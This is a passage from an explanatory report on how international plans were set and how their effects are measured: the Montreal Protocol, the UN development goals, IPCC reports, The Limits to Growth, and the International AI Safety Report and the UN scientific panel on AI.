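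Donors had objected to the panel's method in July. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted it to start from what countries actually consume, not the maximum the treaty allows. The panel had also assumed that 19 developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would ratify it, which it admitted was optimistic. Australia and the United States said the last package had far exceeded what developing countries needed. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon replied that needs were growing. All developing countries must give up HCFCs by 2030 while cutting HFCs.

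The $335 million left over supports the donors' view that the last package was too large for countries to spend in three years. It doesn't show that the work has become cheaper, since money can also go unspent when projects are delayed because a country lacks trained staff or its government approves a plan late. Many delegates in Kigali thought the new sum was too small, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

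Almost all parties have so far met the first HFC limits, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). These figures come mainly from what governments report, however, and would not include illegal production.

The parties could not agree on stronger measures against illegal trade either. Some wanted the secretariat to report on sales through online marketplaces, and others did not. Talks on new monitoring stations also ended without agreement. They had already gone on for several years, according to EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions*. Possible host countries worry about who would be legally liable for a station and who would control its data. Their caution is understandable, since a station that can trace a banned gas to its source may expose a local factory or embarrass a neighbouring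 government. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the World Meteorological Organization warned in September that the ground network tracking the ozone layer itself is shrinking.

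## How the UN sets development goals and counts progress

A country that misses a UN development goal faces no penalty, unlike one that breaks the Montreal Protocol. The UN relies instead on publishing figures on each goal, which voters, journalists and aid donors can use to put pressure on governments. It therefore matters a great deal who chooses the goals and how statisticians measure them. A small group of officials chose the first set in 2001, and negotiators from about 70 countries drafted the second in 2013 and 2014.

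### Eight goals from a group of officials

UN conferences had set targets since the 1960s, often with little effect. David Hulme's history, *The Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, describes a common pattern in which ministers made grand promises, nobody pursued them systematically, and at the next conference they or their successors promised the same or less by a later date. The 1990 World Summit for Children was different because UNICEF, the UN children's agency, kept pressing governments afterwards, and some 155 countries submitted plans.

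By 1995 rich countries were cutting their aid budgets, and their aid ministers wanted something that would appeal to voters. A small group from the OECD's aid committee had junior staff list what the UN conferences had promised, then argued about what to keep. Britain and Japan wanted a single goal on income. The United States preferred concrete aims such as getting children into school, because poverty was not a popular cause with American politicians. The group, whose members were all men, reduced the goal on women's equality to a target for schooling. It also left out a proposal that donors and developing countries each spend 20% of their budgets on basic services. Ministers approved the list in May 1996.

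The UN then drew up its own list for the summit of 2000, which overlapped with the OECD's list but did not match it. For example, the OECD's list included reproductive health care, which the Vatican and a few conservative governments had kept out of the UN's. At a World Bank meeting in Washington in March 2001, a delegate asked which list now applied. Colin Bradford, who had helped write the OECD's list, left the room and came back with copies of a handwritten table matching the two. Officials from the UN, the OECD, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund then merged the lists.

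Jan Vandemoortele, a UN official, co-chaired the group that drew up the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs). Vandemoortele (2011) writes in *The MDG Story* that the group took about six months to settle on eight goals, 18 targets and 48 statistical indicators for measuring progress. With some exceptions, the group kept only targets that already had agreed indicators and solid data. It therefore left out the quality of schooling, the cost of water, human rights and good governance, although governments had mentioned all of them in the Millennium Declaration.

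Vandemoortele says the group copied the targets word for word because UN staff had no authority to change them. But the group did choose the starting year, which changed what the targets required. The 189 governments had promised to cut child deaths by two thirds "of their current rates" by 2015, which implied 15 years of progress from 2000. The group counted from 1990 instead, partly because 15 years seemed unrealistic and partly because most of the earlier conferences had used 1990. This choice by a few officials made the promise much easier to keep, because a cut of two thirds requires a fall of about 7% a year over 15 years but only 4.3% a year over 25.

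### Seventeen goals from a negotiation

In June 2012, governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro called for a new set of goals that would apply to rich countries as well as poor ones. The General Assembly assigned the drafting to a 30-seat Open Working Group. So many countries wanted to take part that 70 of them divided the seats, as IISD (2013) reported. Six countries had their own seats, and the rest shared seats in groups of two to four. Canada, Israel and the United States shared one.

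The UN working group met thirteen times between March 2013 and July 2014, according to IISD's *UN General Assembly Open Working Group on Sustainable Development Goals*. Meanwhile, the UN held consultations in dozens of countries and ran a survey that millions of people answered. All UN members adopted the group's list of goals in 2015 with few changes.

| | Millennium Development Goals | Sustainable Development Goals |
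|---|---|---|
| Drafted by | Officials of international organisations | 70 governments sharing 30 seats |
| Size | 8 goals, 18 targets | 17 goals, 169 targets |
| Indicators at the start | 48 | 232 |
| Apply to | Mainly developing countries | All countries |
| Period | 1990 to 2015 | 2015 to 2030 |

The first list of goals fits on a page. Vandemoortele thinks it succeeded largely by being short and measurable, since he meant it more for politicians, teachers, preachers and journalists than for development experts. In 2011, before negotiations on the new goals began, he warned that adding every worthy cause would make them "overloaded and incomprehensible" to that audience.

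The negotiators came close to doing just that, for understandable reasons. Campaigners had learned how being left off the first list had hurt their causes. A government can also win support for its own cause by accepting everyone else's, so nobody gains much by proposing cuts. But 169 targets are too many for a government to treat them all as priorities, and with so many to choose from, any government can find a few that it is already meeting and advertise those.

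In return, the second list covers subjects that the first ignored or barely touched, such as inequality, energy, justice and wasteful consumption in rich countries. The first list included more aid, fairer trade and debt relief from rich countries, but set no deadlines for them. The second list also has a much stronger international mandate, because governments formally adopted it, which they never did with the first. The General Assembly only "noted with appreciation" the report that had the first goals in its annex, and the US government of the time questioned their authority for that reason.

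### Indicators, reviews and the July forum

The negotiators wrote the targets and left statisticians to work out how to measure them. The Inter-Agency and Expert Group drew up the indicators, and the General Assembly adopted them on 6 July 2017, according to the United Nations (2026). The group sorts the indicators into three tiers. An indicator is in the first tier if it has an established method and at least half the countries in every region concerned regularly produce the data. It is in the second if it has a method but too few countries have data, and in the third if it has no agreed method.

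In 2017 about a third of the indicators were in the third tier, so governments had made many promises without knowing how progress on them would be measured. By 2020 the group had emptied that tier by developing methods for some indicators and replacing or deleting others.

The General Assembly scheduled two full reviews of the indicators, for 2020 and 2025. The first made 36 major changes, such as giving the climate goal its first indicator for total greenhouse gas emissions. The second also added, replaced and removed some indicators, but the list still has a little over 230. Unlike adjustments to the Montreal Protocol, these reviews can change how the UN measures a target but not the target itself.

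More than 50 international and regional organisations contribute to the Secretary-General's annual progress report (IISD, 2026). The report goes to the High-level Political Forum, a UN meeting held each July, where governments also present voluntary national reviews of their own progress. Each government decides when to report and what to include, and nobody grades the reviews. By 2025, all but three of the UN's 193 members, the United States being one of the three, had presented at least one review.

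The reviews can still be useful, because a ministry that has to present figures in New York must first collect them. But they are much weaker than the Montreal Protocol's non-compliance procedure. Outside groups do some of the judging instead. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network, led by the economist Jeffrey Sachs, ranks every UN member each year, most recently in its *Sustainable Development Report 2026*.

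### How the form of a target decides who fails

The Millennium Development Goals called for cutting the share of children who die before age five by two thirds. A country where 200 of every 1,000 children die would have to reduce that number to 67, preventing 133 deaths per 1,000 births. A country where 30 die would have to reduce it to 10, preventing only 20.

Suppose the first country cuts its deaths per thousand births from 200 to 100 and the second from 30 to 10. The first country's reduction is five times as large, but the wording of the target determines whether it has succeeded.

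| Target | First country (200 to 100) | Second country (30 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the death rate by two thirds | Fails (down 50%) | Succeeds (down 67%) |
| Cut the death rate by 50 per thousand | Succeeds (down 100) | Fails (down 20) |
| Cut the death rate to 25 per thousand | Fails | Succeeds |
| Raise the survival rate by 5% | Succeeds (up 12.5%, from 800 to 900) | Fails (up 2.1%, from 970 to 990) |

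In *How the Millennium Development Goals are Unfair to Africa* (2009), the economist William Easterly argued that choices like these had led the UN, the World Bank and several commissions to say, misleadingly, that Africa would miss every goal. He compared five ways of writing each target. One sets a level that everyone must reach, and the other four set a percentage or absolute change in either a good outcome (such as survival) or a bad one (such as death). For every goal with usable data, the UN had chosen a form that put Africa at a disadvantage because of where it started.

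Easterly looked at changes in child mortality over 25-year periods between 1960 and 2005. Among countries that began with higher child mortality than the typical African country had in 1990, only 11% cut it by two thirds. Countries that began below that level did so three times as often. African child mortality had fallen from 260 per thousand in 1960 to 140 in 2005, yet officials described the region as failing.

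The water target, which called for halving the share of people without safe water, shows how arbitrary a target's wording can be. A region that goes from 50% with safe water to 70% fails, because the share without it falls from 50% to 30%, a cut of 40%. A region that goes from 80% to 90% succeeds with half the gain in percentage points, because the share without it falls from 20% to 10%. If the target had been a 40% rise in the share of people with safe water, the first region would have succeeded and the second would have failed.

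Halving poverty is also harder for the poorest countries. In a very poor country, the poverty line falls in the middle of the income distribution, where many people are concentrated. Growth lifts many of them over the line but leaves a large majority of the poor below it. In a richer country, only the thin lower end of the distribution is below the line, so the same growth can lift a large share of the poor over it. In Easterly's simulation, 1% growth in average income reduces the poverty rate by about 0.5% in the poorest countries and 4% in the richest. African economies grew by 5.2% a year from 2000 to 2007, their best seven years on record, but an international panel said they needed 7%.

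Reliable figures on trends hardly existed for two of the goals, on maternal deaths and on diseases such as AIDS, but officials said Africa was failing to meet those as well.

### Replies to Easterly

Vandemoortele had already defended the goals in the International Poverty Centre's *MDGs* (2007). He agreed that calling African countries failures was wrong, but blamed the people who used the goals that way. The group had extended worldwide trends of the 1970s and 1980s to 2015, so the targets applied only to the world as a whole. Each country was supposed to adapt them to its own circumstances.

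Figures in *On setting global targets* (Vandemoortele, 2010) partly support this account. Worldwide child mortality fell from 132 per thousand in 1980 to 103 in 1990, and the target for 2015 was 34. By 2015, the rate would have reached about 31 if it had kept falling by the same number of deaths per thousand each year, but only about 55 if it had kept falling by the same percentage. So the target either continued the earlier trend or required much faster progress, depending on how one projects that trend.

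Hamid Tabatabai, an economist at the International Labour Organization, replied in the International Poverty Centre's *MDG Targets* (2007) that there was little point in having the goals if they only continued past trends. He also noted that a major UN report called them "country goals", and that Vandemoortele's own agency insisted on national progress reports. The world can't reach universal primary schooling unless every country does, so at least that target has to apply to each country.

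Danny Leipziger, a World Bank vice-president, answered Easterly at a debate in February 2008 (transcript, Brookings 2008). He accepted that large percentage cuts in child deaths are less likely when the starting rate is high, and that countries should have their own targets. But he thought this difficulty affected Haiti and Nepal as much as Africa, and he compared the complaint to calling diets biased against fat people. Three of the ten countries with the fastest recent falls in child mortality were African. He also defended the target of universal schooling, because a child who never finishes primary school is worse off for life, however quickly enrolment is rising.

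Easterly worried that the talk of failure would discourage investors. Leipziger replied that foreign investment in Africa was four times as high in 1997–2003 as in 1990–1996. That doesn't address this worry, because the statements Easterly objected to date from 2005 and later.

Leipziger's point about schooling is stronger because it separates two uses of a target. The level of schooling shows what people have, and a child in Niger needs a school as much as a child in Chile does. But the level is a poor measure of how well a government is doing given where it started. Easterly was right that officials had treated it as a measure of government performance.

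Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein (2010), in *How Should MDG Implementation Be Measured*, proposed judging governments by whether progress had sped up since the goals began. On that test, Africa did better than the rest of the world on child deaths. The decline accelerated in 63% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, against 32% of all countries. (Whether the goals caused any of this is a separate question.)

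Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein's method is also biased, however, because it compares absolute changes. If child mortality starts at 100 per thousand and falls by a steady 4% a year, it drops by about 3.4 a year in the first ten years and 2.5 a year in the next five. The method would count this as a slowdown. It also favours countries with high death rates, which have more room for large absolute falls. They acknowledged that they had not corrected for this.

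The Sustainable Development Goals set a single level for child deaths in every country, 25 per thousand or fewer by 2030, instead of following Easterly's advice. A country at 30 has to cut its rate by a sixth, while a country at 200 would have to cut it by seven eighths. The new target aims to give every child the same chance of survival, but it measures a poor country's effort even worse than the old one did.

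### The count in 2026

The United Nations' *Key Messages The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026) gives results for the 139 targets that have trend data. Of these, 36% (about 50) are on track or making moderate progress, 49% (about 68) are moving too slowly, and 15% (about 21) are worse than in 2015. The other 30 targets lack usable trend data, so the UN can show at least moderate progress on about 30% of the 169 targets governments agreed to.

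Headlines from 2024 and 2025 can give the false impression that progress doubled in a year. The 17% in ThePrint's *Only 17% of SDG targets on track* (2024) covers only targets that are on track, while the 35% in SDG News' *UN's António Guterres Warns Only 35% of Global Goals on Track* (2025) also includes those making moderate progress. The UN's combined total rose by one percentage point between 2025 and 2026, or one or two targets.

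The count also gives every target equal weight, so ending extreme poverty counts no more than reforming fishing subsidies. The underlying figures are more informative. Since 2015, nearly a billion people have gained safely managed drinking water, and the share of people using the internet has risen from 40% to 74%. The United Nations reports that 134 countries have met the target on child deaths. But one person in ten still lives in extreme poverty, maternal mortality is nearly three times the target, and none of the targets on gender equality is on track. Aid from rich countries fell by a record 23% in 2025.

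The UN's data on its development goals have improved more clearly than progress toward the goals themselves. Ten years ago the UN had no data for half the indicators, and now it has some for nearly all of them. For some indicators, though, the data cover only a minority of countries or a single year, which is why the UN still can't report a trend for 30 targets.

### The American rejection and the goals after 2030

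In March 2025 a US representative told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects and denounces" the Sustainable Development Goals and would no longer routinely reaffirm them. He called them a programme of soft global governance at odds with American sovereignty. The United States had shared a seat in the group that drafted the goals and had joined the consensus to adopt them. Its part in the drafting gave the goals a wider claim to legitimacy but could not bind a later US government, which could reject them without having to withdraw from a treaty.

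Formal talks on what follows the goals are due to begin at the General Assembly in autumn 2027, according to *Towards a Human rights-Centred, Transformative Agenda Beyond 2030* (Koehler, 2026). Governments are already discussing the subject in the European Union, the G20 and the BRICS group of emerging economies. A summit on the goals will take place in 2027, the first year of a new Secretary-General's term. In *The Future of Development Beyond 2030*, Khoday and Davies (2026), two UN officials in the Caribbean, expect the summit and a scientific report due the same year to be important steps towards a new framework.

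The early proposals differ on whether to replace the present goals after 2030. *No Need for New Goals* (Elsässer and Oo, 2026) proposes keeping them and building permanent institutions to carry them out. *Beyond 2030* (Mbengue, 2026) calls for a new framework with more political realism and stronger accountability for human rights. Keeping the goals would avoid reopening an agreement that governments might not be able to reach again, but it would also keep all 169 targets. The last negotiation took just over three years from the Rio conference to adoption. If talks on new goals start in autumn 2027, governments will have about the same amount of time before the present ones expire.

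## What the plans changed in the world

The UN can count how many of its targets the world has met, but the count doesn't show how much the goals contributed. A plan's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). In a drug trial, researchers estimate the counterfactual from patients who take a placebo. The four plans covered the whole planet, so there is no comparable group of people outside them.

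### Three substitutes for a control group

Some researchers use computer models to simulate what would have happened without a plan. For example, they let CFC emissions grow in a model of the atmosphere as if nobody had restricted them, then compare the result with reality. This works well when the physics is well understood. But the researchers have to assume how fast emissions would have grown, and they cannot tell from the model whether the Montreal Protocol or something else stopped that growth.

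Other researchers look for a break in a trend. If child deaths fell by 2% a year before a goal existed and by 4% a year afterwards, the goal might have caused the extra two percentage points. The method needs only ordinary statistics, but anything else that changed at about the same time can produce the same break. The result also depends on which years the researcher uses for the old trend.

Historians and political scientists trace decisions through letters, minutes and laws to find out whether officials acted because of the plan or had already made up their minds. Done well, this can show that a plan caused a particular decision, but not how many lives that decision saved or how many tonnes of CO₂ it prevented. The method also depends heavily on the memories of participants, who tend to think their own work mattered.

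### The world without the Montreal Protocol

The best-known simulation is by the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues (2009). They assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would grow by 3% a year. By 2020, their simulated world had 17% less ozone than in 1980, and by 2065 it had 67% less. The ozone hole over Antarctica lasted all year, and in the 2050s ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapsed. In the summer of 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn at the latitudes of Europe and the United States was more than twice as strong as in 1980.

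The growth rate matters a great deal over the 78 years from 1987 to 2065. Production that grows by 3% a year increases tenfold in that time, while at 1% a year it only doubles. Three per cent was a plausible guess, since CFC production had grown much faster in the 1960s. But the simulation also assumes that governments would have kept permitting CFCs even when people got sunburned within minutes.

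Estimates for earlier years depend less on such assumptions. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) calculated that without the treaty the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and that a hole would have opened over the Arctic in the unusually cold winter of 2011.

Researchers estimate skin cancers by combining the simulated radiation with data on how exposure affects risk. Arjan van Dijk and colleagues (2013) put the benefit at two million fewer cases a year worldwide by 2030, a reduction of 14%. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates 443 million cases and 2.3 million deaths avoided among Americans alone, but this covers the whole lives of everyone born between 1890 and 2100, so it cannot be compared with an annual figure. Both estimates assume that people would have spent as much time in the sun as they do now. Many would have covered up or stayed indoors instead,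 which would have prevented some of the cancers but would also have been a burden.

CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases. Paul Young and colleagues (2021) estimated that without the treaty, the world would have been about 2.5°C warmer by the end of this century, on top of warming from other causes. The gases themselves would have caused about 1.7°C of that. The other 0.5°C to 1°C would have come from stronger ultraviolet light damaging plants, which would then have absorbed less CO₂. The figure for plants is less certain, because experiments have exposed them to much smaller increases in radiation than those in the simulation.

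The 2022 scientific assessment, on a page published by NOAA, estimates that complying with the newer limits on HFCs will avoid 0.3°C to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The Ozone Secretariat's figure of up to 1°C includes warming avoided through more efficient cooling equipment. Some of this benefit only undoes a side effect of the treaty's earlier rules.

### How much of this the treaty caused

All these simulations compare the real world with one in which nobody regulated CFCs. But some governments would have acted even without a treaty. Several had banned most CFC spray cans in the 1970s, and the United States estimated that it would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) found that many countries had reduced emissions early and by more than the treaty then required. They argued that the original protocol largely formalized what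 its members were willing to do anyway.

That is a serious objection to crediting the 1987 text with the whole difference, but it applies mainly to rich countries in the late 1980s. It doesn't explain why China and India gave up chemicals they had planned to use more of, or why nearly every country did so within about twenty years. Both joined the treaty after other governments offered money and threatened to restrict trade. The treaty's effect is therefore smaller than the simulations suggest, particularly late in the century, but probably still very large. Evidence connects its binding rules to measured changes in chemicals in the air, and none of the other three plans has a comparable record.

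### The ozone layer in 2026

Countries have now phased out 99.5% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Because the chemicals last for decades, their concentration in the air is falling much more slowly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* puts the decline over Antarctica since 2000 at about a third, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared.

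The last two ozone holes differed so much that either one alone could easily mislead. WMO (2026) describes the 2025 hole as one of the least severe in over two decades. It was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, and on its worst day about 37 million tonnes of ozone were missing, compared with an average of 50 million in 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) reports that it reached 27.1 million square kilometres on 18 September, about 90% of the record set in 2000.

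The polar vortex made the difference, while the chemistry had hardly changed. The vortex is a ring of wind that encircles Antarctica in winter and traps the very cold air in which chlorine destroys ozone fastest. Waves of air from the lower atmosphere usually disturb it, but they were weak in August and September 2026, and the vortex stayed unusually large.

Newman, who led the 2009 simulation, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been around 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak. At its September maximum, it would then have been about as large as the record. This estimate is easier to trust than a simulation of 2065 because it changes only the chemicals and keeps the weather as it was.

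The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level in about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries kept their policies in place. Scientists are now releasing the 2026 assessment, which will replace those dates. In November, NOAA and NASA scientists still considered the ozone layer on track to recover later this century.

### The feedstock exemption

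One cause of the delay is the treaty's own text. Its limits do not cover feedstocks such as carbon tetrachloride, which factories use up in making something else. The negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* that both assumptions were wrong. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% now escapes. Use is thus 2.6 times its 2000 level and the leak rate about seven times what was assumed, so emissions are roughly 19 times what they would be if use had not grown and only 0.5% leaked.

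If this continues, Reimann and colleagues expect recovery at middle latitudes to be delayed by seven years (range six to eleven), to about 2073. Without the delay, their recovery date would be about 2066, while the official assessment gives 2040 for most of the world. The study probably measures when chlorine and bromine return to their 1980 levels, which happens later than the return of ozone itself, so the seven-year delay is a better guide than the 2073 date.

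A delay of this length wouldn't undo the treaty's success, but it is a bad result of a decision that seemed harmless in 1987. The parties review the limits on controlled uses every few years, but they kept an assumption about an exempt use as it became less and less true.

### Did the Millennium Development Goals save lives?

The most favourable study of the Millennium Development Goals is by John McArthur and Krista Rasmussen (2018). They compared the rate of progress on a range of indicators before and after the goals, and estimated that about 21 to 30 million more people were alive by 2015 than if the earlier trends had continued. Most of them were in sub-Saharan Africa. Progress sped up most clearly on matters of life and death, such as child mortality and HIV, and much less on hunger and drinking water. McArthur had managed the UN project that advised countries on reaching the goals,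 but he and Rasmussen do not claim that the goals caused all of the improvement.

A simple calculation shows how such estimates work and how fragile they are. In 2000, 76 of every 1,000 children died before age five, according to UN figures from 2015. That rate fell by 1.8% a year in the 1990s and by 3.9% a year from 2000 to 2015.

| Assumed yearly fall without the goals | Deaths per 1,000 in 2015 | Extra deaths in 2015, with 140 million births |
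|---|---|---|
| 1.8% (the average of the 1990s) | 58 | 2.2 million |
| 2.5% (if progress was already speeding up) | 52 | 1.4 million |
| 3.9% (the actual rate) | 42 | None |

Raising the assumed rate by less than one percentage point removes more than a third of the apparent benefit. It therefore matters when the improvement began. Howard Friedman (2013), a statistician at the UN Population Fund, looked for turning points in the goals' indicators and found no general acceleration after 2000. Where progress did speed up, the acceleration had usually begun before then. Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein likewise found that the fall in child deaths had sped up in only a minority of countries.

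These findings conflict less than they seem to. Friedman examined when progress changed across many indicators, while the number of lives saved depends on a few diseases and on the countries where most children die. A sharp improvement in Africa can save millions of people without changing the trend in the typical country or on the typical indicator.

It is harder to tell whether the goals caused that improvement, and the history of the largest health programmes is mixed evidence. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, started in January 2000, eight months before the Millennium Declaration. That July, the leaders of the G8 group of large economies promised new money to fight AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis. This promise became the Global Fund in 2002, with strong support from Kofi Annan, who was promoting the goals at the same time. In 2003 President George W. Bush announced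 an American programme for AIDS treatment, although his government questioned the authority of the goals.

The same concern about poverty and disease produced both the goals and the programmes. The goals may have helped sustain funding, since a health minister or campaigner could point to a promise with a deadline. But cheaper AIDS drugs, debt relief and rapid economic growth in Africa arrived in the same years, and comparing trends cannot separate their effects from those of the goals. The goals do not deserve credit for all 21 million lives saved, and there is no good basis for estimating their share.

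### The Sustainable Development Goals and political language

The best evidence on the second set of goals is about how governments behaved rather than what their behaviour achieved. Frank Biermann of Utrecht University and a large international team (2022) reviewed more than 3,000 studies published between 2016 and April 2021. They looked for changes in how people talk about development, in laws and policies, and in institutions, such as a new ministry or a different budget.

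Many governments, cities and companies adopted the vocabulary of the goals, often using it to describe what they were already doing. New laws and shifts in spending were rare. Governments also tended to pick the goals that suited their existing priorities.

New language can matter later because critics can hold a government to a goal it has publicly accepted. The review covers less than six years, the last of them during a pandemic, which may be too short a time for new language to affect national budgets. But by 2024, nine years into the goals' fifteen-year term, the UN's own count of targets showed no sign of the hoped-for acceleration. The plan has no penalties, so it relied on talk to change policy, but so far it has mostly changed how people talk about policy.

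### From IPCC reports to climate agreements

The IPCC's part in the 1992 climate convention is fairly easy to trace. In its first assessment, in 1990, the IPCC calculated that people would have to immediately cut CO₂ emissions by more than 60% to keep the amount in the air from rising. Ministers discussed the report in Geneva that autumn and called for negotiations on a treaty, and the UN General Assembly opened them in December. Governments signed the convention in Rio de Janeiro eighteen months later.

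But governments were already moving towards a treaty before the report. In June 1988, a conference of politicians and scientists in Toronto had called for a 20% cut in emissions by 2005, and that December the General Assembly had asked the IPCC for possible treaty elements. The report gave negotiators a common account of the problem, which probably made agreement quicker. It had less influence on how much they agreed to do. The United States opposed binding limits, and the convention only asked rich countries to aim to return to their 1990 emissions by 2000.

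Politicians set the 1.5°C target first, and scientists worked out most of its implications afterwards. Small island states demanded the target at the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009 because they feared that 2°C of warming would put some of them under water. Other governments agreed the next year to review the question. IPCC authors took part in that review, but few studies had yet examined how the world could stay below 1.5°C. Governments included the target in the 2015 Paris Agreement and then asked the IPCC for a report on it.

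The IPCC's October 2018 report clearly affected at least one government. It concluded that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting net CO₂ emissions by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and to zero around 2050. One week later, the UK, Scottish and Welsh governments asked the UK's official climate advisers whether the country should change its target in light of the report. In May 2019 the advisers recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament made it law that June, replacing a target of an 80% cut. Britain might have adopted net zero eventually without the report, but hardly as soon or on the same evidence.

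### Credit for lower expected warming

Expected warming has fallen a lot since RCP8.5 was the top scenario, and Hausfather, Peters and Forster attribute about 0.7°C of the drop to better technology and policy together. Their effects are hard to separate because policy helped make the technology cheap. Germany, for instance, guaranteed high prices for solar power from 2000, which gave manufacturers a market while panels were still expensive. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018) attribute about 60% of the fall in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2012 to policies that expanded the market.

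The effects of climate laws are easier to estimate than those of a global plan, because countries passed the laws at different times. Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser (2020) used those differences to estimate that 1,092 laws and policies in 133 countries had reduced CO₂ emissions by 5.9 billion tonnes in 2016 and by 38 billion tonnes in total since 1999. These estimates may be too high, because countries that pass climate laws may also differ from others in ways that reduce emissions.

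Even if the estimate is right, the 38 billion tonnes of CO₂ that the laws had prevented by 2016 equal about one year of emissions. The IPCC's central estimate is that 1,000 billion tonnes cause 0.45°C of warming, so the laws had prevented less than 0.02°C. Nearly all of the 0.7°C therefore depends on future emissions cuts, and it could shrink if governments repealed their policies, as they do in the new High scenario.

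Policy probably accounts for more than half of the 0.7°C, counting its effect on the price of technology. The IPCC's share of that can't be measured in degrees, because many of the policies that mattered most had several causes. Germany had industrial and anti-nuclear motives for supporting solar power, and China wanted an export industry and cleaner city air. The IPCC gave such governments a respected reason to act on climate as well.

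### The Limits to Growth in debate and in decisions

*The Limits to Growth* made "limits" a standard term in environmental politics and pushed economists to work on questions they had neglected. In 1974 the *Review of Economic Studies* devoted a special issue to exhaustible resources, in which Robert Solow and others worked out when an economy could sustain consumption while using up a finite resource. Much of this research aimed to show where the book was wrong.

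Decisions that the book caused are much harder to find. The US Environmental Protection Agency dates from 1970, and the UN decided in 1968 to hold its first big environmental conference, which met in Stockholm three months after the book came out. Both were part of the wave of concern that made the book a bestseller.

In February 1972 Sicco Mansholt, a Dutch member of the European Commission, read a draft of *The Limits to Growth* and wrote to the Commission's president that Europe should stop pursuing growth in national income and plan for lower consumption of goods. Mansholt became president the next month, but several colleagues and the French Communist Party attacked the idea, and the Commission never adopted it. That October, European leaders declared in Paris that economic expansion was not an end in itself and asked for an environmental programme, but they kept growth as a goal.

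The decision with the greatest consequences may have been China's one-child policy, in which the book's authors had no part. Song Jian, a Chinese missile scientist, visited Europe in 1978 and met mathematicians whose population models drew on the Club of Rome's work. His team in China then projected the country's population up to a century ahead, and the results seemed to prove that births had to be drastically limited. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues that these calculations helped persuade China's leaders to demand one child per couple in 1980, and that their scientific appearance silenced colleagues who proposed milder limits.

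Party leaders were already calling for one-child families in 1979, before Song's projections became widely known, so the models may have strengthened the decision more than they caused it. China's birth rate had fallen by more than half during the 1970s, so it is unclear how many births the policy prevented, but it certainly led to forced abortions and sterilisations. *The Limits to Growth* had assumed, at least in its "stabilized world", that couples would choose smaller families, but the researchers had no control over how officials in other countries would use their method.

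## Scientific panels on AI

Governments that want scientific advice on AI have mostly looked to the IPCC for a model. In December 2018 Canada and France announced an international panel on AI along the same lines. The United States objected, and in 2020 the plan became a looser partnership of governments, which ran working groups but never produced a regular assessment of the whole field. Two newer efforts, the International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, do produce such assessments. Both review published research for governments, as the IPCC does, but they work far faster, and neither lets governments approve the text.

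### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where governments agreed to support a shared report on the science. Britain provides the staff and asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to chair the work. Thirty countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD each nominated an expert to an advisory panel. The advisers comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what to publish.

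The International AI Safety Report first came out as an interim version in May 2024. The first full edition, by 96 experts, followed in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. The report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. It divides the risks into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as job losses. According to the 2026 edition, several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

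Even a yearly report goes out of date quickly. Writing on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. About two weeks later, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had done much better than earlier systems on hard reasoning tests, and Bengio had to add a note about it before publication. In late 2025, the team published two short updates between editions.

Lawmakers have made some use of the report. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, summarise a private meeting of officials and experts that July. Participants noted that the report's three risk categories appear in Chinese AI law, and that California's rules on reporting AI incidents draw partly on the report. But the United States backed only the first full edition, not the second.

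### Forty experts and a vote

Setting up the UN panel took much longer than producing its first report. An advisory body to Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the panel in September 2024, and governments endorsed the idea the same month, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote.

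Guterres chose 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to appoint them for three years. The vote was on the list of members, not on whether the panel should exist.

The United States, which had asked for the vote, opposed the list, as did Paraguay. The US delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a related series of meetings, a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's account. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, whom the Ukrainian delegate described as a manager at a state-owned bank. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, the Inquirer reports.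 Another 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote.

The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. They serve in a personal capacity and must not take instructions from any government or employer. Each year they must produce a summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", almost the same wording that the IPCC uses. They can also write short briefs on particular subjects. The resolution excludes military AI, so the panel cannot assess one of the main reasons governments compete over the technology.

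### What the panel found

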